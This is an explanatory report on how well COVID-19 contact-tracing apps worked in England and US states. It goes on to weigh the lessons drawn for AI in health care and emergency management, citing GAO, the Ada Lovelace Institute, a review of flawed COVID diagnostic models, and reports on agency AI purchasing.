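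The estimate of a million cases also assumes that, without the app, everything else that year would have stayed the same, including the lockdowns. With hundreds of thousands more cases, the government might have imposed restrictions sooner. In that case, the app prevented fewer infections than estimated but also spared people some restrictions. Several of the researchers belonged to the Oxford group that had proposed the app, and one worked for the UK Health Security Agency, which had taken it over. These ties do not make the estimate wrong, but a wholly independent evaluation would carry more weight.

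### Washington State

*Evaluation of the effectiveness of Washington State's digital COVID-19 exposure notification system* (Elder, Arrouzet and colleagues, 2024) applies nearly the same model to the year from March 2021 and estimates that the app averted 64,000 cases, with a range from 35,000 to 92,000. The state recorded 1.1 million cases that year, so the estimate implies a reduction of roughly 5%. Most of the alerts came during the Omicron wave, from December 2021 to February 2022.

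| Quantity | Main source | Omicron wave |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts shown | Data from the app's servers and from phones whose owners shared it | 899,000 |
| Alerted users who were infected | Positive tests reported after an alert | 2.2% |
| Of those, users who quarantined | Survey of people who opened an alert | 56% |
| Their onward infections that quarantine could still prevent | Timing of alerts, and studies of how quickly the virus spread | 53% |
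| Cases averted for each infection prevented | State case counts | 7 |

Multiplying the five figures gives about 41,000 cases. The study's own result differs somewhat because it multiplied them day by day. Most of the total comes from the last step. Over the whole year, the app directly prevented only about 8,700 of the 64,000 infections, and the rest are infections that those people would have passed on. The model may count some of these later infections twice, because a person who escapes infection through one chain can still catch the virus through another.

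The 56% figure is better than a pure assumption, but it comes from people who opened an alert and then chose to fill in a survey. These respondents were younger and more often white than the state's population, and people who had stayed at home may have been more willing to answer. Elder and colleagues also attributed all reported quarantining to the alert, though some people would have stayed at home anyway once they felt ill. They therefore tested values from 30% to 80%, which produced the range around their estimate.

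The researchers decided against comparing Washington with states that had no app because population density, politics and vaccination all affect case numbers and may also affect whether a state launches an app. Matching neighbouring English districts reduces this problem, but no similar match exists for a whole American state.

Washington's app was most useful when manual tracing could not keep up. In four weeks around the peak of the Omicron wave, the state recorded 201,000 cases, and its tracers completed 8,200 interviews with infected people and 2,300 with their contacts. In the same weeks, app users reported 33,000 cases and set off 236,000 alerts. By then, users could get the code needed to send alerts by reporting a positive test themselves, without waiting for a tracer.

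The Washington and Pennsylvania apps may have prevented similar numbers of cases per alert. Washington's averted about 59 cases for every 1,000 alerts, within the range of 7 to 69 that Jeon and colleagues found for Pennsylvania. The two models differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that Pennsylvania's main problem was how few alerts its app sent.

### Why the evidence still looked thin

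GAO's 2021 assessment included the *Nature* study among seven modelling studies, which generally suggested that apps could reduce infections and deaths. GAO still concluded that the evidence was limited, because the models relied on assumptions about behaviour that nobody had been able to check. One study of Washington assumed that test results came back two days after symptoms began, but early in the pandemic Americans could wait a week or more.

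The decentralised design made the apps' effectiveness hard to measure, because health departments did not know whom the apps had alerted and so could not ask those people what they did next. Seven of the nine states did not track whether alerted users sought a test or medical care. States asked the CDC how to measure effectiveness, but it had no guidance and decided not to write any because the apps produced so little data. Officials in seven of the nine states still believed their apps had been worthwhile.

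In *Lessons from the App Store* (2023), the Ada Lovelace Institute reviewed evidence from 34 countries and also found it too limited to judge the apps' effectiveness across countries. Governments had released the apps without agreeing on how to define or measure success, and little was known about whether people isolated after an alert. The Institute did acknowledge "indications" that the NHS app had worked. Results varied, and Australia's centralised app found only 17 contacts in two years that human tracers had missed.

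These conclusions are compatible with the estimates of cases averted. The NHS app probably prevented a large number of infections, since two methods with different weaknesses both point that way and the effect grew when the number of alerts did. The exact number depends on how people responded to alerts, which GAO and the Institute said nobody had measured properly. Many further studies reuse the same model, so they add less evidence than the same number of independent studies would. For example, *Defining Key Performance Indicators for the California COVID-19 Exposure Notification System* explains that California's health authorities calculated their cases averted by applying the English figure of 0.79% per percentage point of uptake, so their estimate cannot confirm the English result.

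Timing also partly explains the difference. GAO wrote in 2021, mostly about American apps with little data. Washington's evaluation came three years later and drew on its user survey and anonymous counts of alerts sent in by phones.

Governments had not said in advance what would count as success, so better data would not have settled whether the apps succeeded. In the NHS app's first months, about one in 16 people who received an alert later reported a positive test. Some of the others were infected too, but many people without symptoms could not get a free test at the time. A health minister and someone who lost two weeks' wages might reasonably disagree about whether 13% fewer cases justified that many unnecessary quarantines.

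## What lesson has been drawn for AI, and does the comparison hold?

Laura Holliday, an assistant director at GAO, used the American apps as an example for AI at a summit on AI in health care in Washington on 25 July 2024. On GAO's science and technology team, she had overseen assessments of AI in medical services and a project on COVID-19 modelling. The Alliance for Health Policy's *Lessons Learned From Crisis* (2024) is an unedited transcript of her panel, in which she appears as "Speaker 6". Her comments were part of a discussion and were not GAO recommendations.

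### Preparing before the disruption

Before discussing the apps, Holliday argued that health systems should prepare for disruption by fixing the problems they already know about. Officials knew before the pandemic that hospitals stored data in different formats and struggled to exchange them, and that some hospitals had no electronic records. More progress on these problems would have made the computer systems much more useful in 2020, and AI depends on the same data. Hilary Marston, chief medical officer of the US Food and Drug Administration, told the panel that even the results of a routine blood test for diabetes come in different formats, depending on the hospital's record system.

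Holliday also warned that AI tools often fail when used in a new setting. Developers who train a tool at a major research hospital build in assumptions about which tests and specialists are available and who the patients are, and those assumptions may be wrong in a rural clinic. Tools can also be biased, and some had learned false patterns, such as that smokers or people with asthma were less likely to develop severe COVID-19. People find such errors only if they evaluate the tools.

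The contact-tracing apps were her example of what happens without preparation. The United States still had no national system in 2024. Google and Apple built theirs only once the pandemic was under way, which left little time for the testing a product would normally go through. Holliday listed problems that GAO had found in 2021, including poor accuracy, low adoption and uncertainty about whether the apps worked. A system that might have been very helpful from the start was, she said, "not very useful". (That verdict fits Pennsylvania better than Washington State.)

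She complained that the apps came too late and that nobody had tested them properly. These complaints seem to call for opposite remedies, because states that moved faster would have had less time for testing. Both can be fair only if the testing takes place before the emergency, and most of her advice on AI was accordingly about what to do in ordinary times. Hospitals should learn how a tool works and where it fails, test it on their own patients, and work out how it fits into their staff's routines. She argued that health care was not the place to "move fast and break things", so new tools should start on a small scale. She also suggested a "capability gap analysis", a method from defence planning that would first identify what a future pandemic would demand and then where AI could help.

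### The Institute's advice on evaluation

A year earlier, the Ada Lovelace Institute had drawn a similar lesson, with more emphasis on measurement, in *Answers in the App Store?* (2023), a briefing on contact-tracing apps and digital vaccine passports. The Institute meant it to guide decisions about data and AI in public health and social care, as well as the response to future pandemics.

The briefing separates technical efficacy from effectiveness. A vaccine passport has technical efficacy if it produces a scannable code, but it is effective only if it measurably improves public health. All four UK nations introduced passports in 2021, although the Institute thought it unclear whether vaccinated people were much less likely to infect others. A passport could therefore work as designed and still not slow the virus. AI tools have the same problem when a developer reports a high score on test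 data and nobody checks whether patients do better.

The Ada Lovelace Institute wanted governments to fund evaluation as soon as a pandemic begins, define success together with local health workers, and keep measuring from the first day of use. It also wanted them to compare apps with non-digital measures, because an app might have taken resources from human tracers. This seems unlikely in England, at least financially, because by the Institute's own figures the app accounted for about 0.3% of the £13.5 billion spent on the whole Test and Trace service.

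*Lessons From a Pandemic*, published by the India-based non-profit IT for Change, calls the apps a case of "AI as distraction", in which a tool draws attention away from inequality and failures of government. If this is right, better testing is not enough, because even an accurate app could distract a government from helping people who can't afford to stay at home. Distraction is hard to measure, but the UK's governments did pay people on low incomes to isolate, so the app did not replace that support.

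### Diagnostic models built in a hurry

Most contact-tracing apps were not AI, so the AI that people built during the emergency is a closer test of the lesson. In 2020, researchers wrote hundreds of papers on models to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays and CT scans, or to predict which patients would become seriously ill.

Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2020), in *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate*, searched for papers on this use of machine learning from the first nine months of the pandemic. They found 2,212, of which 415 seemed relevant. They excluded most of these, largely because the papers did not explain their methods well enough, and examined the remaining 61 in detail. None of the 61 described a model that was potentially useful to doctors.

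Papers that applied standard image-recognition networks to X-rays reported accuracies of up to 99%. But some teams compared scans of adults with COVID-19 to scans of children, so a model could score well by telling children from adults without learning anything about the disease. Others used public image collections that anyone could contribute to, so they couldn't be sure that the patients had COVID-19. Only 13 of the 61 papers reported a test on data from a different source, and in one of those the researchers had unknowingly tested the model on its training data. Roberts and colleagues rated 54 of the 61 papers at high risk of bias in at least one respect.

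Holliday described these same failures, in which models learned the wrong thing and their developers did not notice because they had not tested them elsewhere. The review is good evidence that AI built in a hurry can look far better than it is. It is weaker evidence about deployment, because it covered research papers and not the tools that hospitals were using. Roberts and colleagues also did not compare the papers with work from less urgent periods, so it is unclear how much of the poor quality came from haste. The models also belong to an earlier period of AI. They were narrow image classifiers, and many teams had fewer than 2,000 images to train them on, so their failure does not show how well a current model reads a scan.

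In one respect, the lesson applies more strongly to diagnostic models than to the apps. Some evidence about the apps could come only from using them. But a team can test a diagnostic model on stored scans from another hospital before it affects any patient, so urgency is a much weaker excuse for skipping that test.

### Where the comparison is weaker

GAO itself gave a reason to doubt how much anyone can prepare. It warned in its 2021 assessment that further research might produce apps that are "not functional for the next pandemic", because developers had designed the existing ones for COVID-19. For example, an app that counts minutes spent near other people would be of little use against a disease spread by mosquitoes. Preparing with a particular AI product may be even riskier. In GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a senior official at the General Services Administration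 (GSA), which buys goods and services for the US government, compares the AI market to search engines in the early 2000s and advises agencies not to commit to a product that could lose out to competitors, as AltaVista did.

Researchers at Oxford, including some who had proposed the original NHS app, are more optimistic. *Digital pandemic preparedness* (Kendall, Abeler-Dörner and Fraser, 2026) sets out requirements for digital tools that could be used against a range of diseases. The Oxford Martin School announced the paper in November 2026 in *Researchers urge significant 'peacetime' investment in contact tracing apps*, which reports that at least 90 countries deployed apps during the pandemic, with an estimated 600 million users. Many of them arrived only after the first wave and shortly before vaccines. Developers wrote the software quickly, but problems of trust, privacy and integration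 took longer to solve.

This partly answers GAO's objection. The software may be useless in the next pandemic, but privacy rules and procedures for getting test results to users would still be useful. GAO also thought a national strategy based on the existing infrastructure could speed up deployment next time. The Oxford researchers are asking for investment in their own field, but they also acknowledge that the apps had no measurable effect in some countries.

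Matt Hepburn, who worked in the White House office for pandemic preparedness, also challenged the cautious lesson. He had spent 25 years in the field and had worked on the COVID-19 vaccines. He told Holliday's panel that the pandemic's disruption had allowed advances in vaccines that would never have happened in normal times, and that health care now had to choose between embracing the disruption from AI and going back to its old ways. He later asked whether American health care was so good that small improvements would be enough.

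Hepburn was right that waiting harms patients. But the vaccines went through clinical trials before the public received them, and those trials could have exposed a vaccine that did not work. No contact-tracing app had to pass a comparable test before its release. The vaccines therefore support combining speed with a demanding test, which is close to Holliday's view. Speed still reduced some people's trust. Lee Fleisher, a former chief medical officer at the agency that runs Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older Americans, recalled on the same panel that many people took the vaccine programme's name, Operation Warp Speed, to mean that it had gone too fast.

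The comparison is weakest on uptake. Low uptake did great harm to contact-tracing apps, but it is a poor reason to expect AI to fail. A contact-tracing app does one thing and is useless until other people install it, whereas general AI models do many things and can help a single doctor or agency. The Joint Research Centre's *AI can improve disease surveillance in Europe, but human oversight remains essential* (2026) describes exploratory research in which AI pulled together scattered information about outbreaks faster than manual review, which could benefit a health agency even if no other agency used it. General AI is also already widely used, so in the next pandemic nobody will have to persuade millions of people to install something new.

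A minister or a body like the Institute's proposed GATE can decide to stop an app before its launch date, but AI can arrive without any such decision. GAO describes how GSA bought software for tracking building maintenance and received a chatbot it had not asked for. Once AI is in wide use, it may also be hard to withdraw. Fleisher wondered how anyone would find all the hospitals still using an algorithm after its developer had retired it because of serious problems, and whether health care would have anything like the recall letters that car owners get.

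Wide use of AI in public health has not produced much published evidence about whether it works. For *The Current Roles of AI in Public Health Practice*, Harrison (2026) searched for reports from January 2020 to July 2025 on how public health professionals in high-income countries were using AI. Only eight of the 5,400 records found qualified, and most of those eight did not robustly evaluate whether the tools worked. According to one report, a chatbot was ineffective and could undermine trust in the organisation behind it. Many uses of AI never lead to a publication, so there are certainly more uses than the eight reports show. But Harrison excluded outbreaks, so an emergency does not explain the lack of evaluation. Public health bodies seem to neglect evaluation outside emergencies too, which suggests that more time alone would not have produced good evidence about the contact-tracing apps.

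### Are governments readier now?

US agencies have more guidance than they had in 2020. In April 2025 the White House budget office told them to test AI systems before buying them, monitor them afterwards and share lessons through an online repository. GAO then studied 13 AI purchases by GSA and the departments of Defense, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs. In April 2026 it reported that none of the four agencies was systematically collecting lessons from its purchases, because their policies did not require it. Officials said they had been left to work out on their own how to buy AI, much as state health departments had with the apps.

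The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), part of Homeland Security, bought a model that assessed damage from storms and other disasters using aerial images. Its staff found that the model did not distinguish well between types of housing, and they expected it to be less accurate in regions unlike those in its training images. Holliday had described this problem of moving a tool to a new setting. The staff told the vendor but did not record the problem for colleagues who might use the same contract. FEMA kept the vendor for another 12 months, although officials said in February 2026 that they had retired the tool.

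The Department of Veterans Affairs lost similar knowledge. In January 2023 it dropped a system that searched veterans' survey answers for signs of suicidal thoughts, because the improvement over existing tools did not justify the cost. Officials did not record any lessons, even though the department had several other AI projects on suicide prevention.

Another FEMA project shows how urgency can limit testing. The agency wanted to use generative AI to help communities plan how to reduce damage from disasters. It could not meet its deadlines with a new contract, so it used an existing one. That contract did not let it require the vendor to test the product after the purchase. Such shortcuts are tempting because some contracts take two years to award, according to leaders at Veterans Affairs.

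Agencies can recover from a hasty start if they keep track of what went wrong. The Defense Department's Maven programme, which uses AI to find potential targets in images, began without clear requirements because officials wanted results quickly. They found they could not hold vendors to account, so they wrote more specific requirements into later contracts. They also tested several vendors' products under small contracts before committing to larger purchases.

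GAO's 13 cases are not a representative sample. All four agencies accepted GAO's recommendation to require staff to collect lessons, and Homeland Security planned to update its guidance by July 2026.

State and local governments, which would run much of the response to another pandemic, seem to have further to go. *AI and the Future of Emergency Management* (Jensen, Riposo and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 1,179 AI products from 717 companies and matched them to 45 areas of emergency work. The research organisation RAND published the study in August with Aspen Digital, a technology policy programme, and the Markle Foundation, which paid for it. The study comes close to the analysis of needs that Holliday had asked for, but it covers disasters in general and examines only products already on the market.

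Only 12% of the products help with preparedness, compared with 53% for response, although emergency managers spend most of their time on preparedness. More than 40% are general-purpose tools not designed specifically for emergencies. Several obstacles resemble those that states faced with their apps. Few products help different organisations work together, and 62% require technical expertise to connect to existing systems. For fewer than 1% of the products, companies claimed to follow one of the two main standards for managing AI responsibly.

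Jensen and colleagues relied on public information and did not test the products. On actual use, they cite a 2025 survey in which only 3% of state emergency offices made AI available to local or tribal offices, the lowest rate for any technology in the survey. Local offices serving more than 500,000 people were more than twice as likely to have access to AI as those serving fewer than 50,000. Access may have grown since then, but the survey suggests that places with the fewest staff would also get the least help from AI.

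Purchasing is a difficulty too, along with money and skills. In StateScoop's *Emergency management's AI challenge isn't technology — it's implementation, new reports say*, Jeremy Greenberg, an adviser to Aspen Digital, says that many vendors charge by how much text a model processes, which does not fit how governments normally buy things. He recommends that agencies first set rules for using AI, train staff and prepare purchasing guidance.

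Small offices also lack independent advice on which products work. In 2007 the National Research Council, which advised the US government on science, recommended an "honest broker" that would assess technology for disaster managers as a consumer magazine does. Jensen and colleagues found no prominent equivalent for AI products and proposed launching one within a year, though unlike GATE it could only advise.
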